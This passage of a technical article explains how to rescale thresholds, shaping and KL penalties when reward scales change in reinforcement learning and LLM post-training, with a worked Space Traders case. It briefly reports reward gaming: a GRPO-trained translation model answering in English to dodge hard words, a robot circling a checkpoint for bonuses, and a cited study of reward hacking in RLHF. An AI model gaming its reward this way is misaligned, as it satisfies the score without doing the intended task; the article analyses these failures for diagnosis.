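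The designer can find *a* and *b* by working out the new return of two outcomes. When Ding and colleagues redesigned the reward in Space Traders, a success still returned 1 but a failure returned −1 instead of 0. This gives *a* + *b* = 1 and *b* = −1, so *a* = 2. The task required success in at least 88 per cent of episodes, and the threshold became 2 × 0.88 − 1 = 0.76. The paper gets the same number by averaging the new returns of a policy that only just passes:

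$$0.88 \times 1 + 0.12 \times (-1) = 0.76$$

If the threshold had stayed at 0.88, a policy with success rate *p* would have needed 2*p* − 1 ≥ 0.88, or *p* ≥ 0.94. The permitted failure rate would have halved, from 12 to 6 per cent. In Space Traders, this would have ruled out the intended policy, which succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and left only a policy that never fails but takes about 50 per cent longer.

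Forgetting to rescale a threshold can make a requirement too weak or impossible to meet. If the hospital starts scoring a delivery as 100 and leaves the threshold at 0.85, any route that delivers at least 0.85 per cent of its parcels passes, and the robot uses the loading bay. If the hospital scores a delivery as 0.5, no route can reach 0.85, so TLO never compares times, and the robot takes the main corridor because that route delivers the most parcels.

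Some designers set a margin below the best achievable return instead of a fixed minimum. Tercan and Prabhu contrast "I need to get there in 30 minutes" with a demand to be at most 20 per cent slower than the fastest possible trip. A fixed margin only needs multiplying by *a*, since adding *b* shifts every return equally. A percentage margin needs no adjustment for multiplication, but adding *b* changes what it requires. If the best policy always succeeds and success returns 1, "at least 90 per cent of the best return" requires 90 per cent success when failures return 0, but 95 per cent when they return −1.

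### When no single threshold works

The rule works only if *a* and *b* are the same for every policy, and many common reward changes don't meet that condition. Suppose the designer subtracts 0.01 from the delivery reward at every step to discourage dawdling. Without discounting, a 5-step route that delivers 84 per cent of parcels loses 0.05 and scores 0.79, while a 20-step route that delivers 90 per cent loses 0.20 and scores 0.70. The hospital wants to reject the first route and accept the second, but any threshold low enough to accept the second also accepts the first. If every episode had 20 steps, subtracting 0.20 from the threshold would be enough.

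Checkpoint bonuses cause the same problem. If two routes both deliver 90 per cent of parcels, but one of them passes three checkpoints worth 0.05 each, that route scores 1.05 and the other scores 0.90. A third route that delivers only 80 per cent but passes the same checkpoints scores 0.95, which is higher than the score of the 90 per cent route with no checkpoints.

The threshold also depends on discounting, and 0.76 is exact because returns in Space Traders are undiscounted. With γ = 0.9, a success on the second step would return 0.9, a failure on the first step −1, and a failure on the second step −0.9. A policy with 88 per cent success would then average 0.672 if all its failures came on the first step and 0.684 if they all came on the second.

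Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* documents a standard exercise in which an agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 500 steps. By default the agent receives 1 per step, and the threshold for good performance is 475. An alternative setting gives 0 per step and −1 when the pole falls, with a threshold of 0, which an agent can reach only by never dropping the pole. One agent might always drop the pole at step 480, while another lasts all 500 steps in 96 per cent of episodes and drops it almost at once in the rest. Both average about 480 under the default reward and pass. Under the alternative they average −1 and −0.04, so both would pass only if the threshold were −1 or lower, which every possible agent meets.

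The remedy is to keep the thresholded objective separate from the hints. The hospital robot could receive one number each for deliveries, minutes and checkpoints, with the threshold applied only to deliveries. The designer then has to decide how the learner uses the checkpoint number. Adding it to the minutes can change which acceptable route the robot chooses, while using it only to guide exploration affects what the robot tries but not what counts as acceptable.

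Potential-based shaping is the convenient exception. Provided the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, it changes every policy's return from the starting state *s*₀ by −Φ(*s*₀), so the new threshold is

$$\theta' = \theta - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the dock has a potential of 0.3, the hospital's threshold falls from 0.85 to 0.55. When the robot starts in different places, the designer subtracts the average potential of the starting states, which doesn't depend on the policy either.

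The redesigned Space Traders reward fits this formula. It doubles the original success reward and gives every unfinished state a potential of 1, which subtracts 1 whenever an episode ends. A success then yields 2 − 1 = 1 and a failure yields 0 − 1 = −1, and the threshold is 2 × 0.88 − 1 = 0.76, as before.

During an episode, the right threshold depends on what the learner compares with it. Without discounting, the shaped rewards collected on the way to state *s* exceed the original ones by Φ(*s*) − Φ(*s*₀), and the Q-values in *s* are lower by Φ(*s*). If a learner adds the two, the total is lower by Φ(*s*₀) in every state, so one threshold works throughout. A learner that uses only Q-values would need a threshold of θ − Φ(*s*), which differs from state to state. The Space Traders learner adds up average rewards instead of the ones it received, so the terms don't fully cancel, which is why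 the redesigned reward could change its choices.

### Cost limits and clipped rewards

In constrained learning, the agent maximises one return while keeping another, the cost, below a limit. Like a threshold, this limit has to be rescaled when the units of the cost change. If the hospital allows 0.02 collisions per trip and then prices each collision at $50,000, the limit becomes $1,000 per trip.

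Tercan and Prabhu point out that TLO reduces to constrained learning when some policy can meet every threshold at once. Otherwise, the designer can add the constraints one at a time, in order of importance, until no policy satisfies them all. A threshold still set for the old reward scale can stop this process early, and the agent then ignores less important constraints it could have met.

Many constrained learners multiply the cost by a multiplier and subtract the result from the main reward. The multiplier sets how much reward offsets one unit of cost, so it has to change whenever the scale of either one changes. If the reward for a delivery rises from 1 to 100 and the cost of a collision stays the same, a multiplier of 10 has to become 1,000. A learner that adjusts the multiplier by itself may eventually reach that value, but the robot will probably collide more often until it does.

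Clipping cuts off any reward outside a fixed range, often −1 to 1, to prevent very large updates, but it can change the task. If a robot gets 1 for a delivery and −10 for a collision, it should set off when its risk of collision is below 1 in 11. Clipping turns the −10 into −1, and the robot should then accept any risk below 1 in 2. Dividing both rewards by 10 first gives 0.1 and −1, which are within the range and keep the limit at 1 in 11. If the designer rescales the rewards after choosing the clipping range, she needs to rescale both ends of the range too.

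Clipping can also spoil potential-based shaping. Suppose the potential rises by 1 on each of three steps and then drops by 3 in a single step back to the start. Without discounting, the bonuses for a lap add up to zero. After clipping, the agent gains 3 on the way up and loses only 1 on the way down, so it gets a net bonus of 2 per lap.

### Reward scale and the penalty for drift

When a language model's training includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the designer maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of that drift. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, give the best policy for this objective:

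$$\pi^*(y\,|\,x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y\,|\,x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* a response and *r* its reward. *Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Only the ratio of reward to β appears in the exponent, so doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect, because *Z* cancels it.

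Take a prompt with two possible answers. The starting model gives the better one 10 per cent of the time, and the worse one has a reward of 0.

| Reward for the better answer | β | Probability of the better answer under the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 45% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 45% |
| 2 | 2 | 23% |

With a reward of 1 and β = 0.1, the figure is 99.96 per cent. A designer who switches from a 0-to-1 grader to a 0-to-10 grader therefore has to multiply β by 10 to keep the same balance. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) replaces the two settings with one number, the penalty coefficient divided by the reward scale.

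*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that some recent methods omit the penalty to allow larger changes in the policy. Without it, the best policy gives only top-scoring responses, however small their lead, so the reward scale affects the size of the learning steps but not which policy is best.

Two methods with the same optimum can still produce different models. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studies training in which the designer periodically replaces the starting model in the penalty with the current one. Under the formula, *k* rounds give the same best policy as a single round with β/*k*. In experiments, the two approaches reached matching scores on the learned reward model, but periodic replacement gave a significantly higher true reward. The formula is a guide to converting β when the reward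 scale changes, but it can't be used to predict how well the trained model will do.

### What dividing by the standard deviation does

In GRPO, a response's reward relative to its group, known as its advantage, sets how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from it. Because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any rescaling, doubling the rewards no longer acts like halving β. Vojnovic and Yun show that in large groups GRPO behaves as if the penalty coefficient were βσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. For pass-or-fail rewards and a success rate *p*,

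$$\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

With β = 0.04, the effective coefficient is 0.02 when the model succeeds half the time and about 0.004 when it succeeds 99 per cent of the time. The penalty weakens as the model becomes more consistent, even though β is fixed.

GRPO also uses a slightly different penalty, so the exponential formula doesn't apply to it exactly. For a question with two possible answers and large groups, Vojnovic and Yun find that the final probability of the better answer is at least 1/(1 + β²), as long as the starting model sometimes gives it. At β = 0.04, a default in one widely used training library, this minimum is 99.8 per cent, even if the better answer scores only 0.01 higher. Under the exponential formula, the same lead would raise its probability from 10 per cent to 12.5. A lead of 0.01 may be worth acting on if it comes from an exact test, but probably not if it comes from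 a noisy model of human taste.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) raises this objection for graded scores. A group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 varies far more in quality than one with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, but dividing by the standard deviation gives both groups advantages of about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. In a diagnostic run with a 7-billion-parameter model, removing the division led to faster improvement and a higher peak reward. With only two responses per group, the divided advantages show only which response scored higher. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), which studies a related training method, adds that a standard deviation estimated from a few rewards is noisy, and suggests clipping it so that a tiny estimate can't inflate the update.

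With pass-or-fail rewards, the division changes how much each prompt counts. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a question-level difficulty bias, and its variant of GRPO, Dr. GRPO, leaves the division out. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives a weight of 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)) on a small improvement at success rate *p*. The weight is 2 for a prompt the model solves half the time and about 10 for one it solves 1 or 99 per cent of the time.

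Published results differ on how much this matters in practice. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I*, trained models on easy and hard mathematics problems. On the easy set, the rewards soon became nearly identical, and dividing by their small standard deviation made the updates too large and training unstable. On the hard set, the rewards stayed spread out and the division made little difference. They prefer a compromise that subtracts the average for each prompt but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. *Magistral* (2025) compared normalising within each prompt's group, normalising within a larger minibatch and not normalising at all, and found no significant difference in performance or response length. The two findings are compatible if Magistral's problems were hard enough to keep the rewards spread out. Instability is a greater concern when many prompts are easy.

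Removing the division also changes the scale of the advantages. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that, when one response in the group is correct, advantages become nearly 3 times smaller in groups of 8 and up to 10 times smaller in groups of 64 to 128. If the designer leaves β unchanged, the penalty for drift becomes stronger relative to the reward by the same factor. A comparison of training with and without the division may then partly measure the effect of the stronger penalty.

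The division can also change the policy that training converges to. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies a diversity bonus, which makes a response's reward depend on the other responses in its group. The division changed the predicted final probabilities by up to 0.19, and a trained 9-billion-parameter model came within 0.01 of the predictions that included the division, for groups of four and eight.

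### Adding rewards with different ranges

Scaling the total reward has no effect in GRPO, but multiplying one part of it by ten can make the other parts irrelevant. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the parts are uncorrelated, each part's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by that of the sum. For two such parts with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98.

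In a test on translation from English into Japanese, one reward measured accuracy and the other, which varied more, measured readability. Training a small Llama model with GRPO raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English. A separate model acting as judge rated the GRPO-trained model's translations better than the original model's in only 35.6 per cent of comparisons. MO-GRPO, which divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding the rewards together, raised this to 68.8 per cent.

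Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose nearly the same correction in *GDPO*, but for a different reason. Suppose a response can earn one point for each of two rewards. In a group of two responses, normalising totals of 0 and 1 gives the same advantages as normalising totals of 0 and 2, although the second pair differs by twice as much. GDPO normalises each reward separately, adds the results and then normalises the sums across the batch. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. Over five runs, the averages on a separate benchmark were as follows.

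| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The 0 per cent result is a reason not to treat removing the division as a general cure. The correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward, which may have contributed to the result, but ordinary GRPO added the same two rewards and still learned the format.

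*BalCapRL* (2026) proves that adding rewards before normalising makes different trade-offs with the same total indistinguishable. This is a fault only if the designer didn't intend responses with equal totals to be equally good. If she chose the weights carefully, normalising each reward separately can upset the balance she wanted.

Suppose a designer gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −10 for revealing private data. If 90 per cent of answers are correct and 1 per cent reveal data, the standard deviations before weighting are 0.3 and about 0.1. After each reward is normalised separately in large groups, a leak counts about 3 times as much as a correct answer, rather than 10 times. Once leaks fall to 1 in 10,000, each one counts about 30 times as much. These ratios would be the same with a penalty of 1,000, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty.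 She can apply weights after normalising, as GDPO allows, but the relative weight of a leak will still change as the model improves.

Changing the weights may also have little effect when one reward is much easier to earn than another. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Halving the weight on length barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit. They then gave the length reward only if the answer was correct. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, while the share of responses over the limit rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent.

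The general form of this method gives the second reward only when the first reaches a threshold *t*, so the rule for rescaling thresholds applies again. If the designer changes a correctness score from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of −3 to 3, then *a* = 6 and *b* = −3, and a threshold of 0.5 has to become 0. If she leaves it at 0.5, a response has to score 58 per cent of the way up the new range, instead of halfway, before its length counts.

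## A worked case: redesigning the reward in Space Traders

Space Traders has two decisions with three options each, so a designer can work out by hand what every policy achieves and which one a given learner will choose. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020) created the task in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* to show that a common kind of multi-objective learner can miss the best policy when actions sometimes fail. Ding and colleagues then tried to correct the behaviour, first by changing the reward and later by changing the learner.

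### The task and its nine policies

A trading ship leaves its home planet, A, delivers a shipment to planet B and returns to A with the payment. The ship has the same three options on each leg. The direct route is fairly short, but pirates may stop the ship. The indirect route avoids the pirates and always works, but takes longer. Teleporting takes no time but fails most often. A failure on either leg ends the episode.

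Each step gives the agent two rewards. The success reward is 1 when the ship gets home with the payment and 0 for everything else, including failures. The time reward is minus the time the step took.

| Leg | Action | Chance of success | Time if it succeeds | Time if it fails | Average success reward | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | Indirect | 100% | 12 | – | 0 | 12 |
| A to B | Direct | 90% | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5.5 |
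| A to B | Teleport | 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B to A | Indirect | 100% | 10 | – | 1 | 10 |
| B to A | Direct | 90% | 8 | 7 | 0.9 | 7.9 |
| B to A | Teleport | 85% | 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 0 |

A deterministic policy picks one action at A and one at B, so there are nine policies. Each is named after its two actions in order, so DI means direct, then indirect. Under DI, the outward leg takes 5.5 on average, and the 90 per cent of ships that reach B take another 10 to get home, so the average total is 5.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14.5.

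| Policy | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| II | 100% | 22 |
| ID | 90% | 19.9 |
| DI | 90% | 14.5 |
| IT | 85% | 12 |
| TI | 85% | 8.5 |
| DD | 81% | 12.61 |
| DT | 76.5% | 5.5 |
| TD | 76.5% | 6.715 |
| TT | 72.25% | 0 |

The designer wants the lowest average time among policies that succeed at least 88 per cent of the time. Only II, ID and DI qualify, and DI is the fastest. ID is as safe as DI, but its average time is 5.4 higher, so DI is the better choice on these two objectives. DI is faster because flying direct saves 6.5 on the outward leg and only 2.1 on the return. DI also saves another 1 on average because a ship that fails on the way out never makes the slow trip home.

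The success rate and the time are both averages over many episodes, so the criterion is scalarised expected return (SER). If the designer applied the threshold to each episode instead, every failed trip would fall below it, and the agent would have to choose II.

Like the hospital's courtyard route, DI lies in a dent in the frontier, so no weighted sum selects it. Vamplew and colleagues calculate that an agent choosing at random, using TI on 65 per cent of trips and II on the rest, would have a success rate of 90.25 per cent and an average time of 13.2, which beats DI on both objectives. But such an agent behaves very differently from one trip to the next, and some applications need consistent behaviour, so both papers look for the best deterministic policy.

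### Why the original reward leads to ID

The learner is a version of Q-learning that keeps two Q-values for each action, one for success and one for time. It also stores a running average of the immediate reward for each action in each state, since only averages matter under SER. It sums these averages along the episode to get the accumulated expected reward, which tracks what the agent has already collected. In each state, it adds this sum to the Q-values and applies TLO to the totals.

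Accumulating averages stops one lucky or unlucky payment from changing the choice. In the honours thesis *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making*, Ding (2022) notes that this method reliably finds the best policy when rewards are random but transitions are not. Space Traders does not meet this condition because its transitions are random.

Suppose the ship has reached B. Every action at A has a success reward of 0, so the accumulated expected reward for success is 0 whichever route the ship took. The totals at B are therefore 1 for indirect, 0.9 for direct and 0.85 for teleport. Only indirect and direct meet the threshold of 0.88, and direct is faster, so the learner chooses direct. The accumulated time depends on the outward route, but it adds the same amount to all three options, so it can't change their order.

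The mistake is that 0.9 is the success rate only for ships that have already reached B, so a choice based on it leaves out the risk the ship took at A. If the ship also flies direct on the way out, 10 per cent of trips end before B, and only 81 per cent of all trips succeed.

The learner then chooses at A, where the Q-values are already based on a direct flight home. Going indirect gives ID, with a success rate of 0.9. Going direct gives DD, with 0.81, and teleporting gives TD, with 0.765. Only ID passes the threshold, so the learner settles on it, even though DI dominates it. The learner never evaluates DI because it has already ruled out the indirect route home.

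Vamplew and colleagues attribute this to local decision-making. Q-learning assumes that the agent can choose the right action from information about its current state. Adding the accumulated reward to that information accounts for the current episode so far, but under SER the right choice at B also depends on the trips that never reached B.

A second example comes from earlier work on planning by Bryce, Cushing and Kambhampati. An action leads to situation 1 20 per cent of the time and to situation 2 otherwise. The agent needs an overall success rate of at least 60 per cent at the lowest cost. In situation 1, it can pay 50 for certain success or 10 for a 50 per cent chance. In situation 2, it can pay 30 for a 75 per cent chance or give up at no cost. An agent that looks at situation 1 alone rejects the cheaper option, because 50 per cent is below 60. But choosing that option and paying 30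 in situation 2 succeeds 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 70 per cent of the time and lowers the average cost from 35 to 27.

*AETDICE* (2026) likewise says that SER requires "global optimization over the entire policy rather than local, per-action evaluation". In its example, an agent chooses once among three actions. The best policy under SER chooses the first and third actions equally often and never the second, although the second is best when the designer scores each episode separately.

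Researchers may have overlooked the problem because their test tasks rarely involved random transitions. Ding and colleagues point out that the first widely used set of multi-objective benchmarks had three deterministic tasks and one with a single random state.

### What a reward of −1 for failure changes

Ding and colleagues first changed only the success reward, leaving the learner and the dynamics as they were. A failure on either leg now gives −1, getting home gives 1, and reaching B still gives 0. The threshold of 0.88 becomes 0.76 on the new scale. Under the old reward, the accumulated expected reward at B was zero whichever outward route the learner took, and they wanted to change that.

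The average success reward at A is now 0 for indirect, −0.1 for direct (0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1)) and −0.15 for teleport. At B, the averages are 1, 0.8 and 0.7, in the same order. The learner adds the two parts together.

| Action at A | Accumulated expected reward at B | Total for indirect | Total for direct | Total for teleport | Choice at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Direct |
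| Direct | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Indirect |
| Teleport | −0.15 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.55 | Indirect |

After a direct outward flight, only the indirect route home passes the threshold of 0.76. After an indirect outward flight, the direct route home passes too, and the learner takes it because it is faster. At A, the learner therefore compares ID, DI and TI, whose average success returns are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. Both ID and DI pass, but DI takes less time.

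To test this, Ding and colleagues trained the learner 20 times on each version of the task, for 20,000 episodes per run, and recorded the final policy. The step size stayed at 0.01 in one set of runs and fell steadily from 0.01 to zero in another. They report the following numbers of runs that ended with DI.

| Success reward | Constant step size | Decayed step size |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
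| New, with threshold 0.76 | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

With the decayed step size, all 20 runs under the original reward ended with ID, as the hand calculation predicts. The single success with the constant step size was therefore luck. The right-hand column shows the effect of the new reward more clearly because the decayed step size removes most of the noise from the estimates.

### Noisy estimates

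Q-learning estimates averages from individual episodes, and with a constant step size, a few failures or successes in a row will always shift the estimates, however long the agent has trained. Near a threshold, a small error can make the agent switch to a very different policy.

Under the new reward and a constant step size, five runs ended with ID, two with TI, and one each with II, IT and DD. Four of the 20 final policies therefore missed the required success rate, compared with two under the original reward. The numbers are too small to show that the new reward made such failures more likely, but a designer who counted only the runs that reached DI would overlook these failures.

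A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how easily noise can cause a switch. With a constant step size η, the estimate of a success rate *p* keeps fluctuating around its true value with a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)\,\frac{\eta}{2-\eta}}$$

For DI, with *p* = 0.9 and η = 0.01, this is 0.021. DI is 0.02 above the threshold, so its estimate should fall below the threshold about 17 per cent of the time. TI and IT are 0.03 below the threshold, and each one's estimate should rise above it about 12 per cent of the time. When that happens, TLO prefers that policy to DI because it is faster. The new reward doubles both the margins and the noise, so it doesn't reduce this problem.

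Decaying the step size does reduce it, because later episodes change the estimates less and less. In the run Ding and colleagues plot for the new reward, the agent settled on DI after about 16,000 episodes. But decay can't correct a systematic mistake. Under the original reward, it only made the agent choose ID more consistently.

### One extra state

To test whether the new reward would work in other environments, Ding and colleagues added a state, C, after the direct action at A, which delays the failure and its −1 reward by one step. They report that the accumulated expected reward at B is again zero after a direct flight. This implies that only failing ships pass through C, because if successful ships did too, the risk of failing there would lower the total at B.

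The average immediate reward for flying direct from A is now 0, because reaching B and entering C both give 0. The agent receives the −1 when it leaves C, and an agent that reaches B has never been to C. The totals at B are therefore 1, 0.8 and 0.7 after a direct flight, the same as after an indirect one. The learner chooses direct again, so the policy becomes DD, which fails the threshold. ID is the only policy left that passes.

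No run ended with DI under either step size. All 20 runs with the decayed step size ended with ID, as did 14 of the 20 with the constant one, and the other six were spread over four other policies. The extra state only moved the penalty to a step that the learner doesn't count when it chooses at B. It didn't change any policy's success rate or which policy was best.

Ding and colleagues conclude that an environment's structure may make it "difficult or impossible to identify a suitable reward design". Their experiment shows that giving −1 for each failure doesn't always work, but another reward might.

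### Could a better reward have worked?

The calculations in this section follow from the transition table and the learner's rule, and neither paper includes them. They are predictions for a learner with accurate estimates, not training results.

The first explains why the new reward worked at all. The new reward is double the original success reward, plus shaping with a potential of 1 in every unfinished state, so the nine policies keep their order and DI is the best under both rewards.

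The new reward changed the learner's comparison at B. A learner that added up the rewards it actually received would always have a total of 0 for success at B, because any ship that received −1 is no longer flying. Vamplew and colleagues describe such a learner in their 2020 paper, and the new reward would still lead it to ID. The redesign works only because the learner in this case uses averages, which include the failures of other trips.

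The second calculation shows that the new reward can also fail without an extra state. If the designer lowers the required success rate to 82 per cent, or 0.64 on the new scale, the best policy is TI, with a success rate of 85 per cent and an average time of 8.5. But after teleporting to B, the learner gives the direct route home a total of 0.65, just above the threshold, and prefers it to the slower indirect route. Teleporting first therefore leads to TD, which succeeds 76.5 per cent of the time, while flying direct first leads to DD, which succeeds 81 per cent of the time. Both are below the required rate at A, so the learner chooses IT, which is exactly as safe as TI but takes 3.5 longer.

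The learner makes this mistake because the new reward penalises risk on the outward leg only half as much as risk on the return. A 10 per cent chance of failure lowers the expected total by 0.1 on the way out, where failure changes the reward from 0 to −1, but by 0.2 on the way home, where failure changes it from 1 to −1. The new reward leads to the wrong policy when the required success rate is above 76.5 per cent and no higher than 82.5 per cent. With the original reward, this range extends from 76.5 to 90 per cent, so the redesign narrows the range of failure but doesn't eliminate it.

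A reward of 0 for getting home and −1 for failing would weight the failure risks of the two legs equally. This is the original reward plus shaping with the same potential, but without the doubling. The threshold for 88 per cent success becomes −0.12, and for 82 per cent it becomes −0.18. The learner then adds up the two risks and correctly chooses DI in the first case and TI in the second.

This reward isn't perfect either, because it makes the learner slightly overestimate the danger. It adds DD's two 10 per cent risks to get 20 per cent, but the true failure rate is 19 per cent, because the second risk affects only ships that survive the first. If the designer requires 76 per cent success, for example, the learner chooses TI when the faster DT would have been enough.

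In the third calculation, if state C always leads to failure, the designer can give the −1 when the ship enters C and 0 when it leaves, without changing the total reward for any trip. The average reward for flying direct from A returns to −0.1, the totals at B return to 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and the learner chooses DI. In shaping terms, this lowers the potential of C from 1 to 0.

Both repairs base a state's potential on its chance of success. Under DI, a ship at B will certainly get home and a ship at C certainly won't, so their potentials are 1 and 0. In the planning example, the best plan succeeds 50 per cent of the time from situation 1 and 75 per cent of the time from situation 2. Setting the potentials to 0.5 and 0.75 makes the learner's total for that plan equal its true overall success rate of 70 per cent in both situations, so the learner accepts the cheap option in situation 1.

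But the designer needs to know these chances before training, and they depend on both the dynamics and the policy she wants. She can read them from a table in Space Traders, but in a task with thousands of states, estimating them could be about as hard as solving the task. If she already knew that DI was best, she could also reward its two actions directly, since for any known policy there is some reward that makes it optimal.

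"Impossible" is therefore too strong a word for the three-state task, where moving one penalty should be enough. Ding and colleagues argue more convincingly that a general method can't rely on the designer finding such a reward. Their rule of penalising each failure was attractive because it required no knowledge of the dynamics, but the extra state shows that ignoring the dynamics is also a weakness of the rule.

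### Changing the learner instead

Ding and colleagues also kept the original reward and tried two changes to the learner. The first, MOSS (multi-objective stochastic state Q-learning), adds global statistics. It records how often the agent visits each state and the average return of episodes that do and don't include it. When choosing an action *a* in a state, it estimates the average over all episodes:

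$$U(a) = p\,\big[P + Q(a)\big] + (1-p)\,E_{\text{other}}$$

Here *p* is the share of episodes that reach the state, *P* is the average reward accumulated by then, and *E*<sub>other</sub> is the average return of episodes that never reach it. If the ship always flies direct to B, it arrives 90 per cent of the time, and the other episodes have a success return of 0. The estimates at B are then 0.9 for indirect, 0.81 for direct and 0.765 for teleport. These are the true success rates of DI, DD and DT, so only the indirect route home passes.

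MOSS found DI in 15 of 20 runs with a constant step size and in all 20 with a decayed one. Ding and colleagues then swapped the travel times of the two legs. ID now takes 15.5 on average and DI takes 18.7, so ID is the best policy. MOSS never found ID in 20 runs with either step size, and with the decayed step size it chose DI every time.

The cause is exploration during training, when the agent sometimes tries the direct route or teleports from A even though its preferred policy is to go indirect. Some of those ships never reach B, and MOSS includes these episodes in its statistics. MOSS accepts the direct route home only if at least 97.8 per cent (0.88/0.9) of all training episodes reach B. Exploration lowers the share below that, so MOSS rejects the route even for an agent that would normally reach B every time. By hand calculation, the simpler, ordinary learner should solve this version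 by choosing ID under either the original or the redesigned reward.

Ding tried to fix MOSS by alternating between two phases. In one, the agent follows its preferred policy without exploring and gathers the statistics. In the other, it explores and updates its Q-values. With a constant step size, this version found the best policy in 13 of 20 runs on the original task and in only 6 of 20 after the swap. Ding explains that the agent may be following a wrong preferred policy when it gathers the statistics it then uses to choose its next policy. The two phases also add two settings that the designer has to tune by trial and error.

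The second change removes local decisions. At the start of each episode, the agent chooses one of the nine complete policies and follows it to the end. It needs only one pair of estimates per policy, and these converge to the averages in the table of nine policies. The results below are the number of runs that ended with the best policy for each task.

| Learner | Task | Constant step size | Decayed step size |
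|---|---|---|---|
| MOSS | Original | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| MOSS | Travel times swapped | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Whole-policy choice | Original | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Whole-policy choice | Travel times swapped | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Whole-policy choice | State C added | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Choosing between whole policies is also the cleanest test of noise, because the learner makes no local decisions that could mislead it. In one run with a constant step size, a streak of lucky trips twice lifted DD above the threshold, although DD succeeds only 81 per cent of the time. The rough noise calculation predicts that in about 64 per cent of runs, or about 13 of 20, DI will pass while TI and IT both fail. The observed results of 14, 13 and 10 are close to this, so noise alone can plausibly explain most of the failures.

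Whole-policy choice is again limited by the number of policies, which is only nine here but soon reaches billions in larger tasks. Ding and colleagues use it to show that local decisions cause the original failure, and don't propose it for larger tasks. They describe a similar limit in K-learning, a 2024 method by Vincent that bases each choice on the whole trajectory so far. K-learning finds the best policy in most runs on the earlier test tasks, but storing its estimates in a table takes memory that grows exponentially with the number of states.

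For larger tasks, Ding and colleagues recommend looking at policy-gradient methods, which avoid local decisions by adjusting the settings of the whole policy to improve its overall result. One concern was that these methods usually produce policies that choose actions at random, while some applications need consistent behaviour. However, Ding and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Röpke and others in which such policies typically became nearly deterministic during training. Designers can also remove the remaining randomness when they deploy the policy.

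## Decide whether the reward or the learner is at fault

In Space Traders, a designer can list all nine policies and see which one the agent should have learned. In most tasks she sees only that the trained agent behaves badly, and must decide whether to change the reward or the learner. She can often decide by scoring two policies.

### Score the intended policy and the learned one

The designer compares the average return of the policy she wanted with that of the policy the agent learned, using the reward exactly as she wrote it. If the learned policy scores higher, the reward is wrong, because it favours that policy over the one she wanted. If the intended policy scores higher, the learner failed to find it. If the two tie, the reward doesn't capture her preference between them.

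The hospital robot gets a bonus of 0.05 for every visit to the checkpoint. If it has learned to circle there, it earns 2.51 from its first visit onwards, compared with 1.00 for delivering. The reward is wrong, and a better learner would only circle more reliably. If the robot has instead learned to stay at the dock, it earns 0, so the learner is at fault. But the reward is still wrong, and the robot will start circling once the designer repairs the learner. The test compares only two policies, so she should repeat it after every repair.

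In Space Traders, the test points to the learner, because the original reward already ranked the intended policy (DI) above the learned one (ID).

The designer has to score both policies with the same discount factor and starting situations as in training. The checkpoint bonus favours delivering at γ = 0.9 and circling at γ = 0.99, so if she scores them at the wrong γ, she may blame the reward when the learner is at fault, or the reverse. She should also switch exploration off, since random actions lower the score of a policy that has little room for error.

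She also needs enough episodes. If one route delivers 90 per cent of parcels and another 85 per cent, the standard error of the difference after 100 trips each is 4.7 percentage points, almost as large as the 5-point difference. After 1,000 trips each, it is 1.5 points.

### When nobody can run the intended policy

Often the designer is training an agent because she can't write down the intended policy, but she can still score demonstrations. Someone steers the robot by remote control, and she applies the reward function to the recordings, including those of failed trips. If even a clumsy driver outscores the agent, the learner is at fault.

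If the agent outscores the driver, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may be exploiting the reward or may have found a better way to deliver parcels. She can use her separate evaluation measure to distinguish the two. If the agent also delivers more parcels with fewer collisions, nothing needs repair.

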